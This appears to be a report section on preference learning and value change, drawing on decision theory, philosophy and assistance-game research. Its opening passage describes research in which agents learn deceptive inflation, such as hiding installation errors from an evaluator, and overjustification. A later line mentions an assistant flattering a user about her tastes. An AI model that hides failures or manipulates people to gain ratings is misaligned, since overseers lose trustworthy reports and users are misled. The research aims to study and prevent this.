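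When people train an AI system with their feedback, their ratings are derived preferences too. The partly informed evaluator in *When Your AIs Deceive You* illustrates what goes wrong if the learner treats them as fundamental. If G(s) is the total reward she would give a complete sequence of events s, and B(s | o) is the probability she gives that sequence after observing o, she rates what she saw at

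Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

which is a weighted average like Bradley's. Standard reward learning attributes this average to the events themselves.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software for a user and can suppress error messages. Suppose the evaluator values an untouched system at 0, a failed installation with a visible error at −5 and a hidden failure at −6. An empty log could mean that the agent tried nothing or that it hid a failure. If she puts the probability of a hidden failure at 0.1, she rates the empty log at −0.6, well above the visible error. The learner then assigns −0.6 to hidden failures too, so training favours hiding them. If she put that probability at 0.9, she would rate the empty log at −5.4, below the visible error. Her values are the same in both cases. In the paper's own version, with a simulated evaluator, the trained agent switched away from hiding errors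 exactly where the theory predicted.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, the default installation prints nothing when it succeeds, and the evaluator suspects that an empty log means the agent skipped the work. The agent learns to print long logs that she doesn't want to read, because they prove that it did the job. The paper calls this overjustification, in which the agent gets the evaluator to underrate it less but earns less true reward. It calls the opposite failure deceptive inflation, in which the agent gets her to overrate it more and so looks better than a truly optimal agent would. When each sequence of events produces exactly one observation, any policy that she rates highest but that isn't truly optimal must show at least one of these failures compared with a truly optimal policy that she rates lower.

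If the learner knows exactly how the evaluator forms her beliefs, it can look for a reward function that explains her ratings given those beliefs. Sometimes only one fits, apart from an added constant, but sometimes many do. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two equally likely and rates the successful log at 5, the true rewards could be 6 without suppression and 4 with it, or −90 and 100. More ratings of that log can't distinguish these pairs, and an agent trained on the second would suppress errors whenever it could. The paper proves that the remaining ambiguity consists of exactly the changes to the return function that leave all the averages she takes over her beliefs unchanged.

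A learner with the correct belief model found the best policy in three of four simulated settings, while standard learning found it in none. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. However, inferring both beliefs and values from the same choices is harder than inferring values when the beliefs are assumed.

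### Modelling what evaluators believe

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an evaluator who thinks in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. (This is Leon Lang, who also worked on the previous paper, not Jérôme Lang of the sushi example.) This is simpler than assuming that she forms a probability for every possible sequence of events in a complicated system, which nobody does. She likes or dislikes each feature to a certain degree, and she rates an observation by adding up these degrees, weighted by how strongly she believes each feature to be present. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that a simulated hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If the learner knows that they believed this, it can attribute their praise to grasping the ball rather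 than to hovering in front of it.

Lang and Forré also ask when the evaluator's ratings determine her values. Suppose the features are "grasps the ball" and "scratches the table", and in every video she believes either that both happened or that neither did. If she rates a video 7 when she believes both happened, the learner can infer only that the values of the two features add up to 7. If she believes that the robot in another video grasped the ball without scratching the table, and rates that video 10, then a scratch must be worth −3. In general, her ratings determine her values when her beliefs across all observations span the combinations of features that can occur in the environment.

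This still requires a list of her features, which nobody has, so Lang and Forré accept a substitute model if it can represent every pattern of values and ratings that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Such a substitute exists, for example, if a linear map translates its features into hers in a way that fits her beliefs about what she observes. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical.

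Evaluators also have beliefs about what the system can do. Suppose a labeller compares two routes for a robot, a short one along the edge of a staircase and a longer one around it. She may prefer the short route if she thinks the robot is agile and the long one if she thinks it is clumsy, but either way she wants it to arrive quickly and undamaged. If she overrates its agility, she will teach it to take the edge despite wanting it to arrive safely. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a study in which participants' beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected the preferences they gave, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. The paper also bounds the final policy's error by the mismatch between the labellers' beliefs and an idealised set of beliefs. In its synthetic experiments, when labellers assumed that the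 agent would act optimally from each point on, the resulting policies were often worse.

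## Value change: same information, different values

A value change is a change in a person's ranking of her options that remains when we hold her information fixed, so correcting her beliefs doesn't reverse it. Dandekar's labeller, by contrast, would reconsider which route she prefers if someone told her how agile the robot really is. In the sushi example, proof that the fish is fresh would make the diner want it again if he had only smelled something off, but not if he had lost his taste for raw fish.

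"Information" has to include what a person knows about her own tastes. Otherwise Nora's values would count as changing when she ate lentils for a month and learned what she had liked all along.

News can still trigger a value change. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, imagine a capitalist businessman who survives a plane crash and then devotes his life to charity. He learned something from the crash, for instance that he could die on a business trip, but if an actuary had told him that, he would probably have gone on making money. Another of their examples is a racist who gives up his racism after bonding with a new neighbour. This case probably mixes belief change with value change, because he seems likely to have dropped some false beliefs about the neighbour's group as well as coming to care about people he used to disregard.

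The simplest formal model of value change comes from logic. Van Benthem (2008), in *For Better or for Worse*, describes a set of possible worlds, the facts in each, and a relation that orders the worlds from worse to better. Accepting a suggestion, such as "drink beer", deletes every comparison on which a world without beer is at least as good as a world with it. The facts in each world stay the same. Someone who was indifferent between beer and wine now prefers beer. Someone who strictly preferred wine loses that preference without gaining one for beer, because the deletion makes the two incomparable. The logic doesn't explain why anyone would accept the suggestion.

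### Properties that start or stop mattering

Dietrich and List offer a partial explanation. They describe each option as a point x = (x₁, …, xₖ), where xⱼ is its position on dimension j. For a car, the dimensions might be convenience and energy efficiency. At a given time, only some set S of the dimensions motivates a person. She then has a ranking ≽_S, which can change when S changes. She may know exactly where a car lies on the other dimensions, but they don't motivate her.

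Their model has two axioms:

- Only the dimensions in S motivate. If x and y have the same position on every dimension in S, she is indifferent between them.
- Only differences motivate. If adding dimension j to S changes her preference between x and y, then xⱼ ≠ yⱼ.

They officially use a weaker form of the second axiom, which applies only when every possible addition to S would change her preference between x and y. In that case, x and y must differ on at least one dimension outside S.

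Suppose that her rankings are continuous and that at least three dimensions are effective, meaning that each could give her a strict preference if it were the only one in S. Dietrich and List prove that her rankings then satisfy both axioms if and only if there are continuous functions v₁, …, vₖ such that, for every S,

x ≽_S y exactly when Σ vⱼ(xⱼ) ≥ Σ vⱼ(yⱼ), with both sums over the dimensions j in S.

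The function vⱼ gives the worth of each position on dimension j, and it stays the same whatever else is in S. With ten dimensions, ten functions therefore determine all 1,024 possible rankings. With only two dimensions, a person who adds up values in this way still satisfies the axioms, but satisfying the axioms no longer guarantees that she adds up values in this way.

Their car example has two dimensions. Let vⱼ(xⱼ) = xⱼ, and suppose an SUV scores 8 for convenience and 2 for efficiency, while a small car scores 5 and 7.

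| What motivates the buyer | SUV | Small car | She prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convenience | 8 | 5 | The SUV |
| Energy efficiency | 2 | 7 | The small car |
| Both | 10 | 12 | The small car |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Neither |

A buyer who starts to care about efficiency switches to the small car, although she always knew that SUVs use a lot of fuel.

Dietrich and List then add uncertainty by letting her rank lotteries over options, so that one model can contain both kinds of change. Suppose both dimensions motivate her and she thinks that the small car's efficiency is 7 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. Its expected total is 5 + 6 = 11, which beats the SUV's 10. If a newspaper reports that the manufacturer may have faked the tests, and her probability of a 7 falls to 0.4, the total falls to 9 and she buys the SUV. She would also buy the SUV if she had read nothing and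 had stopped caring about efficiency. An independent test that confirmed the 7 would bring back only the buyer who had read the newspaper. (These sums assume that she is neutral about risk. The general theorem allows her attitude to risk to change with S too.)

Since the functions vⱼ never change, a dimension counts either fully or not at all. This additive model therefore cannot directly represent the assistant persuading Nora to care half as much about health.

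*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2010) generalizes this by replacing the sum with a fixed weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties that an option either has or lacks. In one example, a person choosing among four cakes has a weighing relation that puts sweet and healthy first, then healthy only, then sweet only, then neither. If both properties motivate her, she ranks the cakes in that order. If only sweetness does, she is indifferent between the two sweet cakes and prefers either of them to the other two. The second axiom here is that her preference between two options doesn't change when properties that neither option has are added to those that motivate her. If the overlap of any two possible sets of motivating properties is also a possible set, her rankings satisfy the axioms exactly when a single weighing relation generates all of them.

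Dietrich and List argue that fairly weak assumptions make the model testable, although its many rankings might seem to let it fit any behaviour. For instance, if at most three properties can motivate someone at once, she can never sort her options into more than 2³ = 8 levels.

It is less clear whether this is a model of value change. The weighing relation stays fixed, so one could say that the cake eater's values are constant and only her attention changes. Dietrich and List accept that this reading is possible, with stable preferences over the options as the person perceives them, and they think psychological evidence may be needed to decide between the readings. They also leave open whether a property becomes salient through attention, understanding, emotion or mere awareness. This matters for the definition of value change. If a photograph on a menu makes someone forget about her health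 for five minutes, her ranking changes while her information stays the same, but few people would say that she has come to care less about her health. To exclude such cases, we should compare her rankings only when she both knows the same facts and has the same facts in mind.

### Choosing what should matter

People sometimes decide what will motivate them. Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, adapt the model to such decisions. In their main example, an employer compares job candidates by education, experience and race, and she prefers a non-Black candidate to an equally qualified Black one, perhaps without realising it. If Mₜ is the set of attributes relevant to her now and she becomes aware of the attributes in Aₜ, she can next adopt any set M with

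Mₜ \ Aₜ ⊆ M ⊆ Mₜ ∪ Aₜ

She can add or remove only the attributes she has become aware of. She chooses among the sets she can reach this way by a meta-preference, which ranks sets of attributes and may express her moral values. If she becomes aware of race alone, she can keep or drop it. If she objects to discrimination, she drops it and is then indifferent between equally qualified candidates.

Her ranking of the candidates changes even though she has learned nothing new about them. Yet her meta-preference is the same, and it is natural to say that she brought her hiring into line with values she already had. Whether her values changed depends on whether we mean the ones that rank candidates or the ones that rank her reasons for choosing them. Two people with the same preferences and meta-preferences can also end up choosing differently because they became aware of the same attributes in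 a different order.

An observer who sees only that the employer treats equal candidates equally can't tell why. The employer may consider race relevant but give it no weight, or she may refuse on principle to consider it. If both kinds of employer then hear of an affirmative action policy, the first might start to favour Black candidates while the second changes nothing.

### Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes

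If tastes were fixed and universal, as Becker's thesis holds, models of people wouldn't need value change. Stigler and Becker (1977) defend the thesis in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. Whenever behaviour differs, they look for a difference in incomes or prices, including some unusual prices.

One of Stigler and Becker's cases is the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. They assume that people want concerts only as a way to produce "music appreciation". A person's utility is U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else she produces for herself. She produces M from her time and her "music capital", which is roughly her skill at listening. This capital grows with past listening and education, and it makes each hour of listening produce more M.

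Nobody sells music appreciation, but it has a shadow price, the cost of producing one more unit:

π = w/MP − A

Here w is the value of an hour of her time, MP is the appreciation she gets from an extra hour, and A is the value of the time that this listening will save her later by building her skill. Suppose an hour is worth $20. A novice gets one unit from an hour of music, and A is $5, so a unit costs her $15. Years later she gets two units from an hour, and A has fallen to $2, so a unit costs $9. She now consumes more music appreciation because it costs her less, while the function U stays the same.

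This account has consequences that "her taste grew" doesn't. A novice who consumes four units, at an hour each, listens for four hours. Once experience has cut the time to half an hour per unit, she listens for six hours if she wants twelve units, but only three if she wants six. So her listening time rises with experience only if her demand responds strongly enough to the drop in time per unit. Stigler and Becker also expect young people to listen more than they otherwise would, because part of that time is an investment.

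They treat advertising similarly. An advertisement produces what this report classes as a belief change, because it leads a household to believe, correctly or not, that a product yields more of something the household wants, such as prestige. This lowers the shadow price of prestige.

An obvious objection is that music capital can be observed only through the listening it is meant to explain. Mises Daily's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* gives the example of someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, and who would ordinarily say that his tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker could say instead that he has built up vanilla capital, but if every change of taste can be described as a change of capital, the claim that tastes are constant rules nothing out. They admit that their thesis has no direct proof and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. That defence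 is reasonable for music and heroin, where the thesis yields predictions about prices, but much weaker for ice cream.

Sudden changes are also awkward for Stigler and Becker. Dietrich and List mention a person who, after suffering from gallstones, chooses food by whether it is healthy and no longer cares whether it tastes rich. If rich food now gives him pain, he may be avoiding it for that reason, with the same tastes as before. But if surgery has cured him and he still doesn't care for rich food, Stigler and Becker would have to say that the illness destroyed his capital for enjoying it. They would also have to say that the businessman in the plane crash suddenly gained capital for enjoying charity.

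Assuming fixed tastes also leads Stigler and Becker to the normative conclusion that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences has more utility than he would have if someone had stopped him. This follows if we evaluate his whole life with one utility function. But if heroin changes what he values, he is in the same position as Bob, and someone has to decide which of his reward functions should count. A DR-MDP built on fixed tastes would have only one θ for values, so this question could not arise.

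### Is valuing something a belief that it is good?

Dietrich and List think that value change can't in general be explained away as a response to information. For that to work, a person would need to have already given some probability to everything she later came to care about, including things she had never thought of. Learning in the standard theory also only rules possibilities out, so it can't explain someone who keeps switching back and forth unless the modeller adds an enormous number of possibilities.

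According to the more specific desire-as-belief thesis, a rational person desires something exactly to the degree that she believes it to be good. On this view, if Nora comes to want to give up fish for the fishes' sake, she has become more confident that giving it up is good, so her value change is a change in her beliefs about goodness. The philosopher David Lewis attacked this thesis in *Desire as belief* (1988). He was defending the view, associated with David Hume, that beliefs guide our actions but someone without desires would never be moved to do one thing rather than another.

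Let A be the proposition that Nora gives up fish, and let Å be the proposition that A is good. Her probabilities are p, and v(A) is how much she desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis's argument needs four premises:

1. Desire as belief: v(A) = p(Å), and this remains true after any rational change of mind.
2. Conditioning: when she learns A for certain, her new probability for any proposition B is p(B | A).
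3. Invariance: learning that A is true doesn't change how much she desires A.
4. A rational person can learn things that make A and Å probabilistically dependent.

By the first two premises, her desire for A after she learns it must equal p(Å | A). By invariance, it must also equal her earlier desire, p(Å). So p(Å | A) = p(Å), which means A and Å are independent. By the first premise, they must stay independent whatever she learns, which contradicts the fourth premise.

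A single statement can be enough to end the independence. Nora thinks it 50% likely that she will give up fish and 50% likely that giving it up is good, and she treats the two as independent. When a friend whose judgement she trusts completely tells her that at least one of them is true, they are no longer independent for her.

| | Giving up fish is good | It isn't good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She gives it up | 1/4, then 1/3 | 1/4, then 1/3 |
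| She doesn't | 1/4, then 1/3 | 1/4, then 0 |

Her probability that giving up fish is good rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But her probability that giving it up is good, supposing she does, is still 1/2. Desire as belief implies that she should now desire giving up fish to degree 2/3, whereas invariance implies that the degree should be 1/2.

Much of the debate since then has been about invariance. According to *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, both Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce accept invariance, or something that implies it, in their books on decision theory. But Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that it is inconsistent with the standard form of the theory that Lewis himself used. In Jeffrey's theory, a person is neutral about anything she is already sure of, so learning A generally changes its desirability. This blocks Lewis's derivation of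 the contradiction, but it doesn't rescue the simple thesis. Without assuming invariance, Bradley and Stefánsson refute versions of the thesis with only two levels of goodness. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also rejects Lewis's argument as unsound and claims to prove that one of its essential assumptions is false.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, instead replaces the thesis with the claim that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. If we count good as 1 and not good as 0, the expected goodness of Nora's giving up fish is the probability that it is good, supposing she does it. That is 1/2 both before and after her friend speaks, so the conflict disappears. Broome thinks Hume's followers and opponents should both accept this, so it can't settle whether value change is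 belief change. An opponent can still say that Nora learned more about what is good, and a follower can say that the goodness in the formula only reflects what she happens to care about.

Another reply, in *Desire beyond belief*, uses what the paper calls the indexicality loophole. If the goodness of a proposition depends partly on the agent's own state of mind, Å can stand for a different proposition after she learns something, so Lewis can't equate her old and new degrees of belief in Å. But then what counts as good changes with her state of mind, which looks a lot like a value change.

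So even if some version of the thesis is true, the category isn't redundant. Nora believes that the fish is fresh and that killing fish is bad, but a laboratory can test only the first belief, so a modeller would still need a separate variable for each, whether or not she calls both of them beliefs.

### Hunger, craving and mood

Before breakfast, Nora ranks eating above not eating. Afterwards, she ranks them the other way round, though she has learned nothing about the world or her own tastes. Under the definition as it stands, her values have changed, but hardly anyone would say so.

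The problem is that "eating" doesn't fully describe an outcome if she cares whether she is hungry when she eats. We can write her values as v(x, s), where x is what she does and s is the state of her body. Breakfast changes s but not v. We can check this by looking at how she plans for a state she isn't in. If she packs a lunch while she is full, she agrees with her later, hungry self that eating when hungry is better than going without. A bodily state belongs in s if a person ranks outcomes that include it the same way whatever state she is in when she ranks them. If her ranking of those complete outcomes changes, her values have changed.

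The same check works for slower changes. Dietrich and List include the physiological changes of ageing among the causes of non-informational change. An old man who no longer goes dancing has kept his values if he would still go whenever his knees allowed it. Lang and van der Torre's diner, who tired of mustard A, may only have eaten too much of it. If he saves the jar for next year, he probably still values the mustard.

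Craving differs from hunger in this respect. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, the tempting properties of wine would become salient and reverse his preference against drinking. He already knows what would happen, so entering the bar would give him no new information. Unlike Nora, who plans to satisfy her later hunger, he plans to frustrate his later craving. Outside the bar, he prefers abstaining while craving to drinking while craving, but inside, this preference reverses.

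If a man avoids a bar when alone but is happy to go in with a friend who will stop him from ordering, he fears the drinking rather than the craving. If he refused to go in at all, fixed tastes could explain his behaviour, because he might be avoiding the unpleasantness of craving. Stigler and Becker's account of heroin also gives a user with fixed tastes no reason to restrict his own future choices, though it does explain how use can grow while euphoria falls. In their model, past use reduces a person's capacity for euphoria, so each unit of euphoria takes more heroin to produce. If a dose once gave four units and now gives two, a user who cuts back from eight units to six goes from two doses to three.

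His craving may therefore be a value change that lasts while he is in the bar. But he might also still think inside the bar that abstaining is better, and drink anyway. Then his choice has changed without any change in his values, his beliefs or his estimate of his own tastes. A reward learner using the Boltzmann model would have to treat the drink as a mistake, and if he drank every time, it would infer that he valued drinking.

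Moods are even harder to classify because they can act in several ways at once. If gloom takes five points off everything Nora might do tonight, her ranking stays the same. If it makes her expect dull company at a party, it has changed her beliefs, and seeing the guest list might change them back. It could also make her value good company less for the evening. The planning test is less conclusive here than it was for lunch. If a gloomy person turns down an invitation to a party next month, when she will probably have recovered, she may have stopped caring about parties or may just be wrong about how much she will enjoy this one.

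## Self-knowledge: finding out what one already wanted

If the gloomy person has only misjudged how much she will enjoy next month's party, going will correct her self-estimate. We can treat this self-estimate, m, as a probability distribution over the values she might have. She gains self-knowledge when she revises m to better fit her actual values, v, which stay fixed.

People choose by m because they have no direct access to v. Suppose Nora has never eaten durian, a fruit that some people love and others can't stand. She thinks her enjoyment of it is equally likely to be 1 or 5, so her estimate is 3. She knows from years of eating mango that it is worth 3.5 to her. One taste of durian will move her estimate to 1 or 5. If it moves to 5, she will rank durian above mango for the first time, although she would have enjoyed durian just as much the day before.

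A revision of m can also be a mistake. An assistant might flatter Nora into believing that she is the sort of person who loves opera. Her self-estimate would change but her values wouldn't, and she would know herself less well than before.

### Adaptive utility

Standard decision theory lets new information change a person's probabilities but not her utilities, as Cyert and DeGroot (1987) point out in *Adaptive Utility*. In their model, first presented in 1974, she is uncertain about her utility function. They quote the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote that an organism doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese.

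In this model, a person considers several possible utility functions u(x | v), one for each v, and gives each a probability m(v). She values an option x at the average

Σ m(v) · u(x | v)

After trying x, she compares the enjoyment she expected with the enjoyment she got and updates m by Bayes' rule. The update raises the probability of whichever v made her experience more likely.

For a single choice, this works like ordinary expected utility. Nora expects 3 from durian and 3.5 from mango, so she eats the mango. With two days of fruit ahead of her, two mangoes give 7. If she starts with durian, she expects 3 on the first day. On the second day she will eat durian again if she loved it and mango if she didn't, which is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 4.25 on average. The total is 7.25, so she should try the durian, even though she expects to enjoy it less than a mango. Over a week, starting with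 durian gives an expected total of 28.5, compared with 24.5 for eating mango every day. Cyert and DeGroot's *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987) describes such tasting as an investment whose return is information.

The economists Erdem and Keane fitted a similar model to three years of liquid detergent purchases by American households. A version in which buyers considered what they would learn from trying a new brand fit the purchases slightly better than one in which they bought whatever seemed best at the time. But the buyers were mainly learning how well a detergent cleans, which is a fact about the detergent, so most of this learning is belief change.

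Learning about one's own preferences is often hard to separate from learning about the world or from a change in tastes. Cyert and DeGroot note that how much someone will enjoy a steak dinner at a particular restaurant is closely related to whether the restaurant cooks good steak. In another example, a homeowner no longer wants to sell at her asking price once somebody offers it. They treat this as learning about her preferences, but she also learns from the offer that buyers will pay more than she thought. They also think fads fit their model, because people may drop a product after revising their beliefs about how much they like it. But when a whole country stops wearing a style of trousers within a year, it seems more likely that tastes have changed.

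The average over possible utility functions also needs a common scale. Suppose Nora is 70% confident that she would love durian, so her estimate for durian is 3.8, which beats mango's 3.5. If we multiply all utilities by ten in the case where she dislikes durian, durian gets 10 and mango 35. She still prefers mango in that case, but the averages are now 6.5 for durian and 12.95 for mango, so she should choose mango. The same problem came up with the two Bobs. It is less serious for fruit, because a mango tastes the same to Nora whether or not she likes durian, and that fixes the scale.

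### Why learning has no expected direction

By a Bayesian's own prior, the expected value of her next estimate equals her present one. To see why, let P(e) be the probability she gives to getting evidence e, such as a good or a bad tasting. After e, her estimate is Σ v · P(v | e), summed over the possible values v. Averaging over everything she might experience gives

Σₑ P(e) · Σᵥ v · P(v | e) = Σᵥ v · Σₑ P(v and e) = Σᵥ v · P(v)

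and the last expression is the estimate she started with. For the durian, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. The same is true if one tasting doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a tasting goes well with probability 0.8 if she loves durian and 0.2 if she doesn't. A good tasting then moves her estimate to 4.2 and a bad one to 1.8, which again average 3. If she expected the tasting to raise her estimate, she should already have raised it.

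The property concerns the average change, so most changes can still be in the same direction. If Nora is 90% sure that she loves durian, her estimate is 4.6. It has a 90% chance of rising by 0.4 and a 10% chance of falling by 3.6.

A drift in tastes doesn't have to obey this rule. Someone who starts drinking black coffee may enjoy it at 2 today and confidently expect to enjoy it at 4 by the summer, because she knows that people get used to it. Her estimate of her current enjoyment can be right on both dates and still rise by a predictable 2 points. (Her forecast for the summer is 4 from the beginning. It obeys the rule, because it is an estimate of one fixed number.)

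Now suppose that an AI system arranges tastings for 1,000 people who all start with Nora's 50:50 prior, and 950 of them end at 5. The average estimate has risen from 3 to 4.8. There are several possible explanations:

- The priors were wrong. People may be too pessimistic about food that smells bad. None of them need have been unreasonable, because each may have been unsure whether people in general like durian. That is a single uncertainty, and it was resolved in the same way for everyone. A similar result with many unrelated foods would be harder to explain like this.
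- The system selected the people or the experiences. It may have invited only those it expected to love durian, or served only perfect fruit. If Nora knows that 95% of the people it invites love durian, the invitation itself should move her estimate to 4.8, and the tasting should then cause no further change on average.
- Tastes changed. The system may have served durian in sweet ice cream, week after week, until people acquired a taste for it.

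One person's move from 3 to 5 isn't evidence for any of these, because she had given that result a 50% chance. Selection doesn't make the final estimates false either, but choosing someone's experiences to push her estimate in a particular direction may still be manipulative.

An average change of zero doesn't prove that people are only learning, because tastes that drift up as often as down would also produce it. Bayes' rule also implies that if we square each change in a person's estimate and add up the squares, the expected total can't exceed the variance she started with. For Nora, that variance is 4, and moving from 3 to 5 already gives a total of 4. An estimate that goes from 3 to 5, then to 1 and back to 5, has a total of 4 + 16 + 16 = 36. If the average total over many people with her prior is far above 4, they are not simply Bayesians learning about a fixed taste. They may still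 have fixed tastes, since people often overreact to their last meal.

### Helping someone who is still learning

Left to herself, Nora might try too few new things. Could an assistant help her if it can't tell how much she enjoys anything? Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study this question. A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem named after slot machines. Each of its N arms pays out at random, with a fixed average that the player doesn't know. She wants to keep her regret low, which is the total amount she loses by not always pulling the best arm. If μ* is the best arm's average and μ(aₜ) is the average of the arm pulled in round t, then

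regret = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

In the assistive version, the person suggests an arm in each round, based on the rewards she has received so far. A robot sees her suggestion and pulls either that arm or another one. She then sees which arm it pulled and receives the reward, which the robot never observes. The arms' average rewards represent her values, which stay the same throughout, and her record of rewards determines her estimate of those values.

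A robot can easily help someone who already knows her values. If she suggests the best arm more often than any other, and her suggestions are independent from round to round, the robot can pull the arm she has suggested most often, and its total expected regret stays bounded however long they play. No robot can guarantee this when the person is still learning her values. For some set of payoffs, even a player who sees the rewards has expected regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the robot has less information than she does.

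A robot that always pulls the arm a learner has suggested most often can go badly wrong. Suppose Nora knows one restaurant well and tries a better one on a bad night. She goes back to suggesting the old one, the robot follows her suggestion, and neither of them gets any more evidence about the better one. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a greedy learner, who always suggests whatever has looked best so far, can get stuck with the robot on the worse arm forever. A better robot keeps returning to every arm, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise pulls the learner's most frequent suggestion. The average regret per round then falls to zero, provided that the learner suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other.

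People who learn well on their own are not always the easiest to help. Suppose someone plays a game where each pull of an arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and she follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift", choosing the same arm again after a 1 and a random other arm after a 0. On her own she does poorly, because she keeps leaving the best arm after bad luck. But if she instead suggests arms to a robot that decides which one to pull, the robot can infer exactly what the last reward was from her suggestion. It can then use the best possible bandit strategy as if it had seen the rewards itself.

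Chan and colleagues tested this in simulations with four arms and 50 rounds. They trained one robot for each simulated person, and another for a person who already knows which arm is best and picks it most of the time. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the correct model of her | Robot assumes she knows the best arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
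| Usually picks the arm with the best record, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as she thinks it is the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising but uncertain arms, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot could have avoided the loss in the last row by copying the person, so that loss comes from imperfect training. In the other rows, the correct model always helped, and assuming that the person knew the best arm usually did harm. For three of the five learners, an observer who made that assumption had a worse estimate of the payoffs after seeing five choices than before seeing any.

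The information in the person's suggestions limits how reliably any robot can identify the best arm. If each of N arms is equally likely to be the best, a robot that errs with probability at most f needs suggestions that carry at least (1 − f) · log₂N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. With four arms and a 10% error rate, that is 0.8 bits. In the simulations, assisted regret was lower when the first five suggestions carried more information, with a correlation of −0.82.

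In one variant, the robot goes first and either pulls an arm or lets the person choose. The trained robot began by trying all the arms for her benefit, then watched which one she chose, and finally pulled that arm itself. A robot trained for someone who already knew which arm was best skipped trying them all.

This model scores the robot by what the person actually enjoys, whereas the earlier restaurant assistant gained from raising Nora's rating whether or not she would enjoy the food. In the bandit, raising her self-estimate helps the robot only if it leads to better meals. But the people in the experiments were simple programs, and the robot needed a suitable model of how they learned. The first learner in the table benefited only from the robot trained for her. The fixed averages are also a strong assumption. If Nora's third durian made her like durian more, the robot's first phase would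 partly be creating her tastes, and the model could not represent this.

Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, extended the model to an overly risk-averse person, with rewards the robot can observe. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) is about inferring what a learner wants. Most other recent assistance games, including those in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, keep the usual assumption that the person knows her own goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) comes a little closer, because its human can't identify for herself which actions would improve her situation.

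Related work does model people who are unsure about rewards. In *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026), a system makes recommendations to one person after another. Each person cares only about her own result, but the system needs some of them to try uncertain options so that it can learn. Nora's tasting involves no such conflict, because she herself will use what she learns.

### Is there anything to discover?

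All these models assume that v exists before anyone learns about it. The economist Charles Plott makes a similar assumption about choice in general in his discovered preference hypothesis, which appears in the 1996 book chapter *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. It holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. Their first choices in an unfamiliar situation are impulsive, and repeated decisions with real stakes and feedback bring their choices closer to what they want.

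The psychologist Paul Slovic disagrees. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), he argues that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. The paper opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". For the first umpire, m is an estimate of v that may be wrong. For the second, m and v are the same. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third, for whom v doesn't exist until someone asks.

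His main evidence is preference reversal. In a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people bets like these, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24;
- a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. But when they named their lowest selling price for each bet, they priced the second higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the first bet, 87% still priced the second higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that they could keep taking money from people who persisted in this pattern, without anyone playing the bets.

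In 1979, Plott and David Grether ran experiments meant to discredit the psychologists' work on preference reversals as applied to economics. They addressed thirteen possible flaws in that work, including that the experimenters had been psychologists, but the reversals persisted.

Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later found that only 10% of reversals came from circular preferences. In the rest, choosing and pricing gave different answers, mostly because people priced the long shot too high relative to their own choices. They probably did so because a question about dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts. When the prizes were restaurant dinners, cinema passes and the like, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

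The method of asking can matter even more when lives are at stake. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same preference.

Two later sets of experiments support Plott. Slovic reports that they eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott (1986) also points to successful models of bidding, speculation and signalling that assume rational choice, though he concedes that direct tests can reject the theory.

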